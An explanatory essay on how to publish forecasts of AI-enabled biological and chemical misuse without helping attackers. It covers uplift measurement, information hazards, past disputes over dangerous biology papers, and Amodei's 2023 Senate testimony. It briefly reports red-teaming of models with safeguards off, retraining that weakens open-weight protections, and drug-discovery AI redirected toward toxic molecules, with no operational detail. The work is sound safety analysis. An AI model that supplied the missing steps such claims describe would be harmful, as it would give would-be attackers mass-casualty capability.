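# Stating when AI could enable catastrophic misuse without helping attackers

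## What a timeline claim says, and how its details can do harm

AI developers, research institutes and professional forecasters publish estimates of when AI could help people cause mass deaths, most often with biological weapons. These estimates are timeline claims, which state when AI will give some group of people a particular harmful ability and how likely that is. Developers need these claims to decide how soon to build safeguards, and governments need them to decide whether to pay for defences that take years to prepare.

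A timeline claim is of little use unless somebody can check it, and checking requires detail. Some of the detail that would make a claim convincing would also help an attacker. This risk varies a good deal from one part of a claim to another, so it helps to examine each part separately.

### The parts of a claim

A complete timeline claim has seven parts: who gains the ability, which ability it is, what baseline the speaker compares it with, how much harm follows, how probable all this is, by what date, and with which safeguards in place. Here is an invented one about a minor nuisance:

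> There is a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2028, an AI model on general sale, with its safeguards on, will enable 25% of untrained pranksters to make a convincing crop circle in one night, compared with 5% using a search engine, and that pranksters will ruin more than £1 million of wheat in one year.

Changing one part and leaving the other six alone produces a different claim.

| Part | In the sentence | Replacement | Effect |
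|---|---|---|---|
| Who | untrained pranksters | surveyors with a hired crew | Most surveyors could do it already, so the claim hardly concerns AI any more. |
| Ability | a convincing circle in one night | a correct written plan for one | The claim is far easier to satisfy, and a plan flattens no wheat. |
| Baseline | 5% with a search engine | 22% with last year's AI model | The gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to 3, though just as many pranksters succeed. |
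| Harm | over £1 million of wheat in a year | nothing stated | Farmers learn what pranksters could do and cannot budget for what they will do. |
| Probability | 30% | "could" | No outcome counts against the claim. |
| Date | by 31 December 2028 | "soon" | The day never comes on which anyone can mark it wrong. |
| Safeguards | on general sale, safeguards on | a copy with the safeguards removed | The claim now concerns what the model can do, whatever ordinary customers get. |

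Speakers can easily leave the actor vague. Righetti's 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sorts potential attackers into five classes by training and money. The lowest class is one to five people with a basic home set-up, between $10,000 and $1 million, and at most an undergraduate degree. The second is equally small groups with relevant doctorates, the third is groups with up to tens of PhDs and as much as $100 million, and the fourth is larger groups with purpose-built facilities and perhaps state backing. The fifth is a world-class team with up to $10 billion. "Bad actors" could mean any of these, and the same AI model would help them to very different degrees. Righetti studies lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

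### Compared with what?

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with AI, compared with the same person using other sources such as the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H the performance of people working without it. For the pranksters, U is 25/5, or 5. A ratio lets researchers compare tasks scored in different units, but it hides the absolute size of the increase. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives a U of 5. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

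When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio U becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable, and they want it to trigger the closest scrutiny. But this sign is unreliable in a small trial. If 5% of people would succeed unaided, ten unaided participants will all fail about 60% of the time. If even one person in the AI group then succeeds, U will be infinite by chance.

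The choice of baseline causes more trouble than the arithmetic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk with no language models in use, and marginal risk as the risk the models add. Other evaluators compare a new model with a web search, or with the models already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that, under the last comparison, total risk can grow exponentially if each release only has to be little worse than its predecessor. If each of five successive models lets 3 percentage points more pranksters succeed than the one before, the success rate rises from 5% unaided to 20% with the fifth model, although no developer has reported an uplift above 3 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this pattern a "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that baselines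 also differ between developers.

There is still a case for comparing a new model with what is already on the market. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little danger by itself if it only repeats what people can get cheaply elsewhere. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much danger it adds, while a government preparing for an epidemic needs to know the total danger. A claim that gives both figures serves both readers, though neither figure is easy to get in biology. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted blamed uncertain data, variation between environments, and the tacit knowledge of laboratory work, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and seldom write down.

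### Five events that people confuse

Public discussion of AI and biological weapons tends to run together five events:

1. A model passes a test.
2. A model helps people in a laboratory.
3. A model with that ability becomes available without safeguards.
4. Someone attempts an attack.
5. Mass casualties follow.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model would help someone in a laboratory, because most tests don't involve people using the model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that evaluators usually score a model's answers alone or ask people only to judge them. They recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people with the model. Even such a trial has to use a proxy, a harmless task chosen because success at it should indicate ability at a dangerous one. They suggest that results on the proxy should explain more than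 a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25). This standard is modest, since a proxy could meet it and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

A laboratory result does not show whether people can get a capability without safeguards. A developer may test a model with its safeguards off but sell it only with them on, so an alarming result may describe a version that customers cannot buy. But when a developer releases open weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run, users can retrain the model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that such retraining can further weaken its protections. A test on release day therefore does not establish what people will be able to do with the model a year later.

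Attempts and casualties depend on people and luck as well as on software. Righetti supposes that AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who could build a virus of a given complexity by 10 percentage points, that it also helps them plan, and that nobody adds new safeguards. He estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus would then rise about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. He expects far fewer than one in a million capable people to try in any year, and he expects those who gain the ability through AI to be less inclined to try than trained biologists. He gives an attack about a one-in-five chance of causing an epidemic. These are one author's judgements, and his 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Still, they show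 how an epidemic caused by a lone attacker could remain unlikely in any given year even if about a million people were able to engineer a virus.

His estimate also has no date. It is a conditional forecast, meaning that it gives a probability on the assumption that AI has reached the stated ability. Anyone who quotes the 1.0% as a prediction for next year has added a timeline claim that Righetti did not make.

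### How true information does harm

The standard term for the danger in publishing such things, "information hazard", comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). It means a risk of harm from spreading true information. Bostrom sorted these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs; sometimes the news that something is possible is enough to start somebody working on it.

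Attention hazard is the kind most relevant to timeline claims. It is the risk of harm from drawing attackers' attention to a promising idea, even one already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do damage, so an attacker faces a long search for the one most likely to work. Experts who announce which possibility worries them most shorten that search. An attacker may have lacked only a reason to look at a public idea, so the common defence that "it was all on the internet anyway" fails, or is at least incomplete.

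There is some historical support for this. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme of its own, and that the public repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols led Japan to believe that Western powers thought them useful. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, gives a different account of the al-Qaeda case, in which the group's deputy leader began the programme after reading Western biomedical publications and followed methods he found there. Both accounts may be right, but the first suggests that experts should be careful how they voice their fears, and the second that journal editors should be careful about publishing methods.

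Silence also does harm. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is worth having. Lewis and colleagues add that arguing publicly over whether to release something draws attention to it. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish criticise the habit of ending a discussion by calling it an information hazard, even when the material is already available and nobody may explain the objection. People who could have built a defence never hear of the problem, and careless researchers continue dangerous work because no one has warned them.

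### When anyone can publish

Suppose that several careful people hold the same hazardous finding and each is free to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that publication will then happen too often, even if all of them want only the common good. In their model the act has a true value, V*, which nobody knows. Each person sees V* plus a random error and acts if the result looks positive. When V* is in fact negative, a single person gets it wrong with some probability p, and the probability that at least one of N people gets it wrong is

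P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the true value of publishing is −1 and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about half with four people and 82% with ten. It rises even though nobody is biased towards publishing, because the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone.

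Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people in this position should hold back enough that the group as a whole does not act too often. They could pool their reasoning first, though if the information is hazardous, pooling it may spread the hazard. Each could also set a higher bar for acting. In a version of the model where the true values of possible acts are scattered around zero, each person should act only if they estimate the act's value at above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Or they could defer to a majority vote or to an institution such as a journal's screening procedure.

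Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that much of what people now count as progress came from people acting alone whom a majority would have stopped. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that older societies had strong pressures against dissent, which the curse happened to offset. A further answer applies to dangerous biology, where a group that wrongly stays silent can still publish the next year but cannot take back what it wrongly publishes. The arithmetic of the curse probably does overstate the problem, because it assumes independent errors,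 and colleagues who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three recommendations

Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can clearly separate safe biology from dangerous biology, and they offer three recommendations for deciding case by case.

They advise researchers to anticipate the hazard before doing the work, because once a result exists, several people know it and the dispute over publication has begun. Researchers should ask how much the information would add to what is widely available, whether it supplies the hardest missing piece, which may be a skill rather than a finding, and whether cheaper technology will soon make it more dangerous. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* takes the same approach. It has researchers assess a project's information hazards when they propose it, again within eight weeks of the start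 and no later than the midpoint, and once more before publication.

The next recommendation is to weigh how much the information would help good and bad actors, which depends on who the bad actors are. An easily discovered fact is fairly safe to share if they are few and sophisticated, since they know it already or soon will, but publishing it can be risky if they are many and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it alone. Warnings about AI and novices concern the second group, so the fact that any expert could have worked out the details is a weak argument for including them.

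Finally, researchers should disclose in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. This often means a compromise between full openness and secrecy, such as verifying who gets access, or announcing a discovery without spelling out the misuse that one could infer from it. Biologists and journal editors have fought over several such compromises, so there is a record of how they work in practice.

### Outcomes and means

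For a timeline claim, the most useful distinction is between detail about outcomes and detail about means. Outcomes cover who acts, how many people suffer, how likely it is and by when. Means cover operational detail, such as materials, steps, techniques and targets. If the crop-circle sentence also included which tool the pranksters would use and which fields nobody watches at night, those details would help a prankster. Someone checking the claim in 2029 wouldn't need them, because she only has to count successful pranksters and ruined wheat.

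RAND's guidelines similarly recommend publishing the results of intermediate-risk research without the methods or the sensitive data. Two parts of a timeline claim are hard to separate into results and methods. The first is the ability, because describing it too precisely begins to reveal the means. Righetti partly avoids this by defining a threshold as a trial result, in which a stated share of graduates must succeed at a task of stated difficulty. The second is the evidence. Anyone can score a dated probability once the date has passed, but a minister who must act before then will want to know why the forecaster said 1% and not 10%, and an honest answer may identify the barriers an attacker would have to overcome.

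In principle, a claim can be precise about actor, outcome, probability and date without revealing the means. This works in practice only if readers will act on a number when they cannot see all the reasons for it.

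## Four earlier decisions about publishing dangerous findings

Researchers and journal editors had to weigh warning the public against informing attackers well before the question came up for AI models. Three of the best-documented decisions concern laboratory biology, and one concerns a drug-discovery program. Between them, the people involved tried most of the available options: publishing everything, asking for redactions and then dropping the request, withholding one crucial piece of data, and announcing a striking total without the individual results.

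### Mousepox, 2001

In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the worry was that somebody might use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

The scientists chose to publish, and nobody who could have stopped them objected. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the head of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, contacted the government, which found no breach of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. That was a weak test, because the treaty forbids developing and stockpiling weapons, and a paper can comply with it and still help an attacker. A better argument, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to the government, was that another group might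 make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. The *Journal of Virology* published the paper, including its methods, in February 2001.

The authors deliberately drew attention to the danger. East Bay Express' *Publish and Perish?* recounts that they put out a press release warning of the implications for biological warfare and calling for stronger treaties. Newspapers covered the story heavily that January and returned to it after the anthrax letters in October. Yet much of the underlying idea was already in print. Ron Jackson, one of the authors, counted four earlier papers on a related effect in another animal poxvirus, and the journal expected no trouble because it had published similar work in 1996 and 1998. Only the vaccine's failure and the publicity were new. The publicity is an example of an attention hazard, although drawing attention was also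 the purpose of the warning.

The paper did reach defenders. Lewis and colleagues report that some experts credit it with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, and with prompting work on drugs against smallpox. The virologist Mark Buller later did a similar experiment in the United States for biodefence, and told the Los Angeles Times for *Creation of a Deadly Virus Sets Off Furor* that he received hate mail for it. Other scientists at the Australians' institution complained that the experiment should not have been done because anyone could have predicted the result. If they were right, the paper mainly informed unskilled attackers.

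### Bird flu, 2011–2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference that he had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result with a different method. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

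The editors asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for its opinion. In December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish only if the authors removed the information needed to repeat the experiments. Authorised researchers would still get the complete papers, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The board also feared that full details would draw more laboratories into the work and that one of them might have an accident, Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

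The authors disagreed with the recommendation. Philip Campbell, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, called it "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service on infectious disease. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. In February, the World Health Organization convened 22 experts in Geneva, who supported full publication. Butler called this result unexpected in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

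At the end of March the board met again, with revised manuscripts and a classified briefing, and reversed its decision. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The request for redaction had stood for just over three months. In April, Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, announced that full publication could go ahead, as Medical Xpress (2012) reported.

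NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the split. The majority thought that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and airborne, and that the papers therefore gave nobody the means to do harm soon. The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that his virus seemed as pathogenic as its natural parent, and that the data were "immediately and directly enabling". The majority also expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The minority answered that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain before it spread. These eighteen experts disagreed even with the full data, and an outsider judging a redacted claim about danger has much less evidence.

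All eighteen agreed that the government badly needed a way to share sensitive results with vetted people, and the December compromise had depended on one. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* traces the difficulty to a 1985 presidential directive, which in effect left researchers with only open publication or classification. Classifying work that scientists had already done in open laboratories was impractical, so editors facing such papers have almost always published them in full. The reversal is therefore only partial evidence that the details were safe. Some members may have favored full publication because they thought the only alternative, publishing nothing, was worse.

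Redaction also came far too late to keep the subject quiet. Fouchier had described the virus in very alarming terms before the board saw his manuscript, and the international press then covered the argument for months. The government later adopted new rules for vetting proposals before funding them, but Lewis and colleagues consider the dispute over publication largely unresolved.

### A toxin with a secret sequence

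In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported a new botulinum toxin, which they had found through a case of botulism in a baby. None of the antitoxins they tried could neutralise it. They called it type H, the first new type in more than 40 years. After consulting several federal agencies, they published the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rule that authors must put sequences in a public database. A Popular Science headline, *New, Incurable Botulinum Strain Has Top Secret DNA*, publicised both the supposed lack of a cure and the secrecy.

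KRCU Public Radio (2014) reported that for a time nobody else could confirm the claim or work out how to protect the public if it was true. When scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) obtained the strain, they found that existing type A antitoxin worked against the new toxin. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of these early results, published the sequence in December 2014, about 14 months after the original announcement. In June 2015, the CDC group and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a study in which a licensed antitoxin completely blocked the strain's toxins in mice and cell cultures. They judged the supposed type H to be a variant of type A. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the Californians had used an older military antitoxin that may have lost potency, though she called this a guess.

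So the alarming part of the claim was wrong, and the public did not learn this for well over a year. Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, approved of leaving the sequence out of the journal but objected to keeping it from other researchers. He argued that the Californians could have shared it under confidentiality agreements, and that because they did not, others had to determine it again. He also thought they could have sent the bacterial strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps before publishing. The slow sharing of the strain probably delayed the correction more than withholding the sequence did, since the CDC group needed live bacteria to test antitoxins. But the sequence would have revealed the resemblance to type A and given people an early reason to doubt the claim.

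Lewis and colleagues lean towards disclosure in this case, partly because the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror and not a global catastrophe. If the original report had been right, the sequence would have been more useful both to an attacker and to the laboratories trying to develop an antitoxin. Keim proposed giving such data to a neutral third party, or setting a date on which its owners must release it.

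### The missing half of the record

The historical record will tend to make openness look better than it was. Keim could describe the harm from withholding because it left traces: dates, duplicated work, and a public error that stood too long. If an attacker gave up because the sequence was unavailable, nobody would hear about it. Researchers can also point to smallpox drugs that the mousepox paper encouraged, while anyone who failed in an attempt it inspired has every reason to keep quiet. Even after an attack, it may be impossible to tell whether a publication caused it.

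A long period without attacks is weak evidence about whether publishing a dangerous finding raised the risk. Suppose that publishing a paper doubled the yearly chance of an attack, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of twenty years without an attack would fall only from 98% to 96%. These cases can show how errors get corrected and how redaction goes wrong in practice, but we cannot use them to estimate how often publications cause attacks.

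### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to speak about possible misuse. To prepare, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and his colleague Fabio Urbina set their software, which they normally use to avoid toxic molecules, to look for them instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that in under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new structures that it predicted to be more toxic than an existing nerve agent.

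Ekins and Urbina stopped there, without narrowing the list down or making or testing anything on it. In 2022, they and two co-authors published a peer-reviewed commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that gave the length of the list and the software's running time. The commentary withheld operational detail, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. Nobody appears to have released that detail since. Ekins and Urbina also briefed the White House science office and proposed safeguards, including vetting users of such software and a hotline for reporting misuse.

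Coverage repeated the number but dropped some of its qualifications. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from a co-author's university, described "40,000 molecules that were highly toxic", although it added that nobody had made any. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) called the predictions "toxic molecules" in its subheading and the chemical agents "bioweapons" in its text. Blaze Media's *An AI designed to find new drugs created 40,000 potential chemical weapons* called all the molecules new, though the list included known chemical weapons.

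Four years later the figure reappeared in the debate over whether to slow AI development. In September 2026 the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review ran an article about AI executives' warnings of catastrophe. Its editors put the 40,000 molecules and the six hours in the headline, though the English original's title had no numbers. The summary of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) ("The day AI produces bioweapons") describes the molecules as toxic, omitting "predicted", and places them beside a report that users had asked Anthropic's models how to make dangerous pathogens. But what a specialist chemistry program can do for its developers is poor evidence of what a general chatbot can do for a novice in biology. The summary does add that many scientists think present safeguards are sufficient. A similar total appeared that November, when Infobae's *Laboratorio de Ghana hizo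 que su IA diseñara más de 6.000 posibles* (2026) reported that a Ghanaian laboratory's model had proposed more than 6,000 possible toxins, none of which anyone had made.

As a claim about weapons, "40,000 in six hours" lacks an actor, a baseline, a probability of harm and a date, which are nearly everything a timeline claim needs. The count itself depends on how long the program ran. The list would contain 400 highly toxic molecules if 1% of the predictions were correct, and 20,000 if half were. Nobody knows which is closer, and finding out would require making the molecules.

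Nor did would-be attackers lack candidate agents. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the security scholar Margaret Kosal points out that even known agents are difficult to make and handle safely, and that unstudied ones are harder still. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has repeatedly failed in practice, and that regulation might be premature without better evidence. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, replied in effect that generating candidates quickly could still speed up a weapons project. That is plausible for a team that already has the chemists and the laboratory, but it gives little reason to expect that the program would enable anyone else to make a weapon.

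The demonstration did establish that people with ordinary drug-discovery software could redirect it towards harm with very little effort. The researchers could have reported this without giving a total, and they were right not to verify the list. Readers could have learned more from a test with a harmless proxy. Researchers could ask the same kind of program for molecules with some innocuous property, synthesize a random sample of them and report what share actually have it. That would show how far to trust the predictions, though it would still leave out the chemistry that Kosal describes.

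## Dario Amodei's "two to three years" before the US Senate in 2023

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two to three years AI might put large-scale biological attacks within reach of many more people. Unlike the previous year's claim about 40,000 molecules, this one had a date. The three years ended in July 2026. Whether he was right depends on which version of the claim one uses, and his written version is too vague to be judged right or wrong.

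### What he wrote

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei divided the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, which he defined as the next two to three years. He wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that Anthropic had studied whether AI could supply it. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that they could supply "all the missing pieces", "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Many more people could then have the technical capability for a large-scale attack. He did not say how many of them would try, or predict that an attack would happen.

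Amodei based his extrapolation on a rule of thumb that measures the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips grew two- to fivefold each year, that their speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year. Together these rates imply that power grows between 5.7-fold and 20-fold a year, which amounts to 32-fold after two years at the slow rate and 8,000-fold after three years at the fast one.

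Even a precise growth figure would not settle what that growth means for biology. A system with 32 times the power might fill in all the missing steps, or only a few more. Anthropic's public evidence on this point was a remark, in a post the day after the hearing, that its models seemed more capable as they got larger.

That post, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), is the company's fullest public account of the study behind the claim. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model through a private interface without the public version's safeguards. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas studied. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone,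 and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought the risks might become real in two to three years "rather than five or more".

The phrase "rather than five or more" suggests that the date is approximate and that Anthropic was choosing between two broad periods. Amodei's medium-term category covered the nearer one. Neither document contains a calculation that produces a figure of two or three years.

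Amodei told the senators he would describe the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered any senator a fuller private briefing, and said that officials and private research institutes had already been briefed and "found our results disquieting". In public he did not name a pathogen or any of the steps. An attacker who read the testimony would have learned that AI might soon be useful, which is an attention hazard, but would not have learned how to use it.

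### How the claim changed

Amodei had only a few minutes to speak, so he read a shortened version of his written testimony. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he kept the "substantial risk" and the two to three years but dropped the condition that made the danger depend on guardrails. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), an independent record of the hearing, has the same wording. He had written that more people might have "the technical capability to conduct" an attack, but he told the senators that AI would be "enabling many more actors to carry out" attacks. He then immediately mentioned the safeguards Anthropic had added to its own models, so an attentive listener could still have inferred that safeguards mattered.

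When answering questions, he went further and said the biological risks he had described were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". "Likely" normally means a probability above 50%, while a substantial risk can be well below that. His answer was unscripted, and he may not have intended a stronger claim, but nobody in the room could tell.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, had read the written testimony and restated the claim before Amodei spoke. "A number of you have put the timeline at 2 years," he told the witnesses, referring to the time left before the most severe biological dangers appeared. He added that it might be less, because the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of algorithms were increasing so quickly. Amodei had already based his extrapolation on growth in these three things, so Blumenthal was counting them twice.

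Later Blumenthal merged Amodei's claim with one about superhuman AI, which he said all the witnesses agreed was perhaps a couple of years away. He described an AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own. Amodei answered that the biological risks would probably come in two to three years and that truly autonomous systems would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also testified, said the timeline was very uncertain and could be a couple of decades.

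Reporters had to shorten the claim again. The Washington Post's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* (2023), reprinted by the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ, gave only the early end of the range. The Washington Times (2023) opened with an unqualified prediction and gave the risk and the dates further down. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) mentioned the weapons in the same sentence as AI overtaking human intelligence. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), moved the weapons from the medium term to the longer term. Fox News did best, quoting the key spoken sentence in full, but the quotation lacked the condition because Amodei had not said it.

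| Version | How likely | When | What it lost from the written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speech | "substantial risk" | 2–3 years | the guardrails condition |
| Amodei's later answer | "likely" | 2–3 years | the condition and the weaker probability |
| Blumenthal's opening | no doubt expressed | 2 years, perhaps less | the condition, the probability and the third year |
| IBJ reprint | "could" | "as little as two years" | the condition, the probability and the third year |
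| The Washington Times, first sentence | "will" | "not-too-distant future" | the condition, the probability and the dates |
| Fox News, first sentence | "could" | "just a few years away" | the condition, the probability and the dates |
| Bloomberg | "possibility" | medium term | the condition, the probability and the number of years |
| Akin Gump | "possibility" | "longer-term" | the condition, the probability and the dates |

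Leaving out the condition mattered most, because the condition implied that safeguards could reduce the danger and so gave Congress a reason to require them. Without it, Congress had only a prediction to believe or disbelieve. Dropping a year from the range mattered less, given how rough the range was, but it could still have affected decisions that take years to carry out. Amodei himself told Senator Josh Hawley that new American chip plants would take five to seven years, too long to be ready for dangers two to three years off.

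### Evidence that outsiders could not check

In autumn 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reviewed, in *Propaganda or Science*, every source on biological risk cited in a policy paper that argued against openly releasing highly capable AI models. The policy paper used a news report of Amodei's testimony as evidence about Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, but his warning was about later systems.

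1a3orn rated Anthropic's statements the best of this evidence but still far too weak a basis for policy. Readers could not tell from them what a "small" effect was, how confident Anthropic was about the future, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet for the same information, or how an attacker with textbooks and journals would compare. Knowledge may also never have been the main obstacle. If nearly all the difficulty of making a weapon lies in equipment, materials or practical skill, a chatbot that supplies every missing fact makes the task only slightly easier.

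The essay exaggerates in places, such as its claim that nobody outside Anthropic could see the data. Outside experts had helped produce the data, and Anthropic had briefed officials on the findings. But a briefing is a poor substitute for an audit. Officials heard the findings from Anthropic, and the public then heard from Anthropic that the officials were worried. Nobody independent reported having checked the work.

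Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were "highly sensitive". Several commenters on the essay replied similarly. A biologist wrote that there were very good reasons not to make the detailed case public. A co-author of one of the criticized papers declined to explain at length why some obstacles were lower than people thought, because the explanation would itself be an information hazard. This is a strong argument for withholding the model's answers. It is also a strong argument for withholding the list of steps on which the model did well, because an attacker could use that list to decide which parts of the work to give to a chatbot.

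It is a much weaker argument for withholding the study's design. RAND (2024) published an exercise in which teams played attackers and planned an operation. Researchers randomly gave some teams a language model and the internet, and the others the internet alone. Experts then scored the plans. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* likewise recommended measuring risk as uplift. A reader can learn how many people took part, what tools they had and how the groups' scores compared without learning anything about making a weapon.

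Secrecy was only one reason the comparison was missing. Anthropic's post listed measuring the speedup from a model compared with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. Its statement that a model could help more than the internet was therefore an informed judgement, and apparently not the result of a trial. Someone listening to the testimony couldn't tell which evidence was being kept secret and which Anthropic had not yet gathered.

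Amodei told the hearing that regulation would "all be a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risk, and he asked Congress to fund better measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in charge. He did not apply this to his own claim, even though he was asking senators to act on a risk that they could not measure either.

### Why nobody can score it

Amodei gave no number for "substantial", so his claim is compatible with any outcome. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance at 1%, and the ability had not arrived by July 2026. If "substantial" meant 10%, Amodei would have given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%, so their forecasts would be almost equally good. If it meant 60%, Amodei would have given it only a 40% chance, and the sceptic would look like a much better forecaster.

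Amodei gave no standard for deciding when a model has filled in one of the "missing pieces", and only Anthropic and the people it worked with or briefed know which steps he had in mind. The standard matters a great deal because, as Anthropic pointed out, doing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time will succeed about 90% of the time. Without a standard, evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether either model fills in all the pieces.

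The public evidence from the period does not settle whether the prediction came true. In March 2025, twenty months after the hearing, Anthropic reported a small controlled study in which its latest model gave novices some uplift on tasks related to weapons. But even the best plan from a participant using the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. This counts against AI already being able to fill in everything, at least for novices using that model, though sixteen months of the three-year window remained. Anthropic and OpenAI later announced that some models were near or past biological thresholds, and other researchers ran a laboratory trial with novices, but those thresholds and tasks were not defined in the same terms as the prediction.

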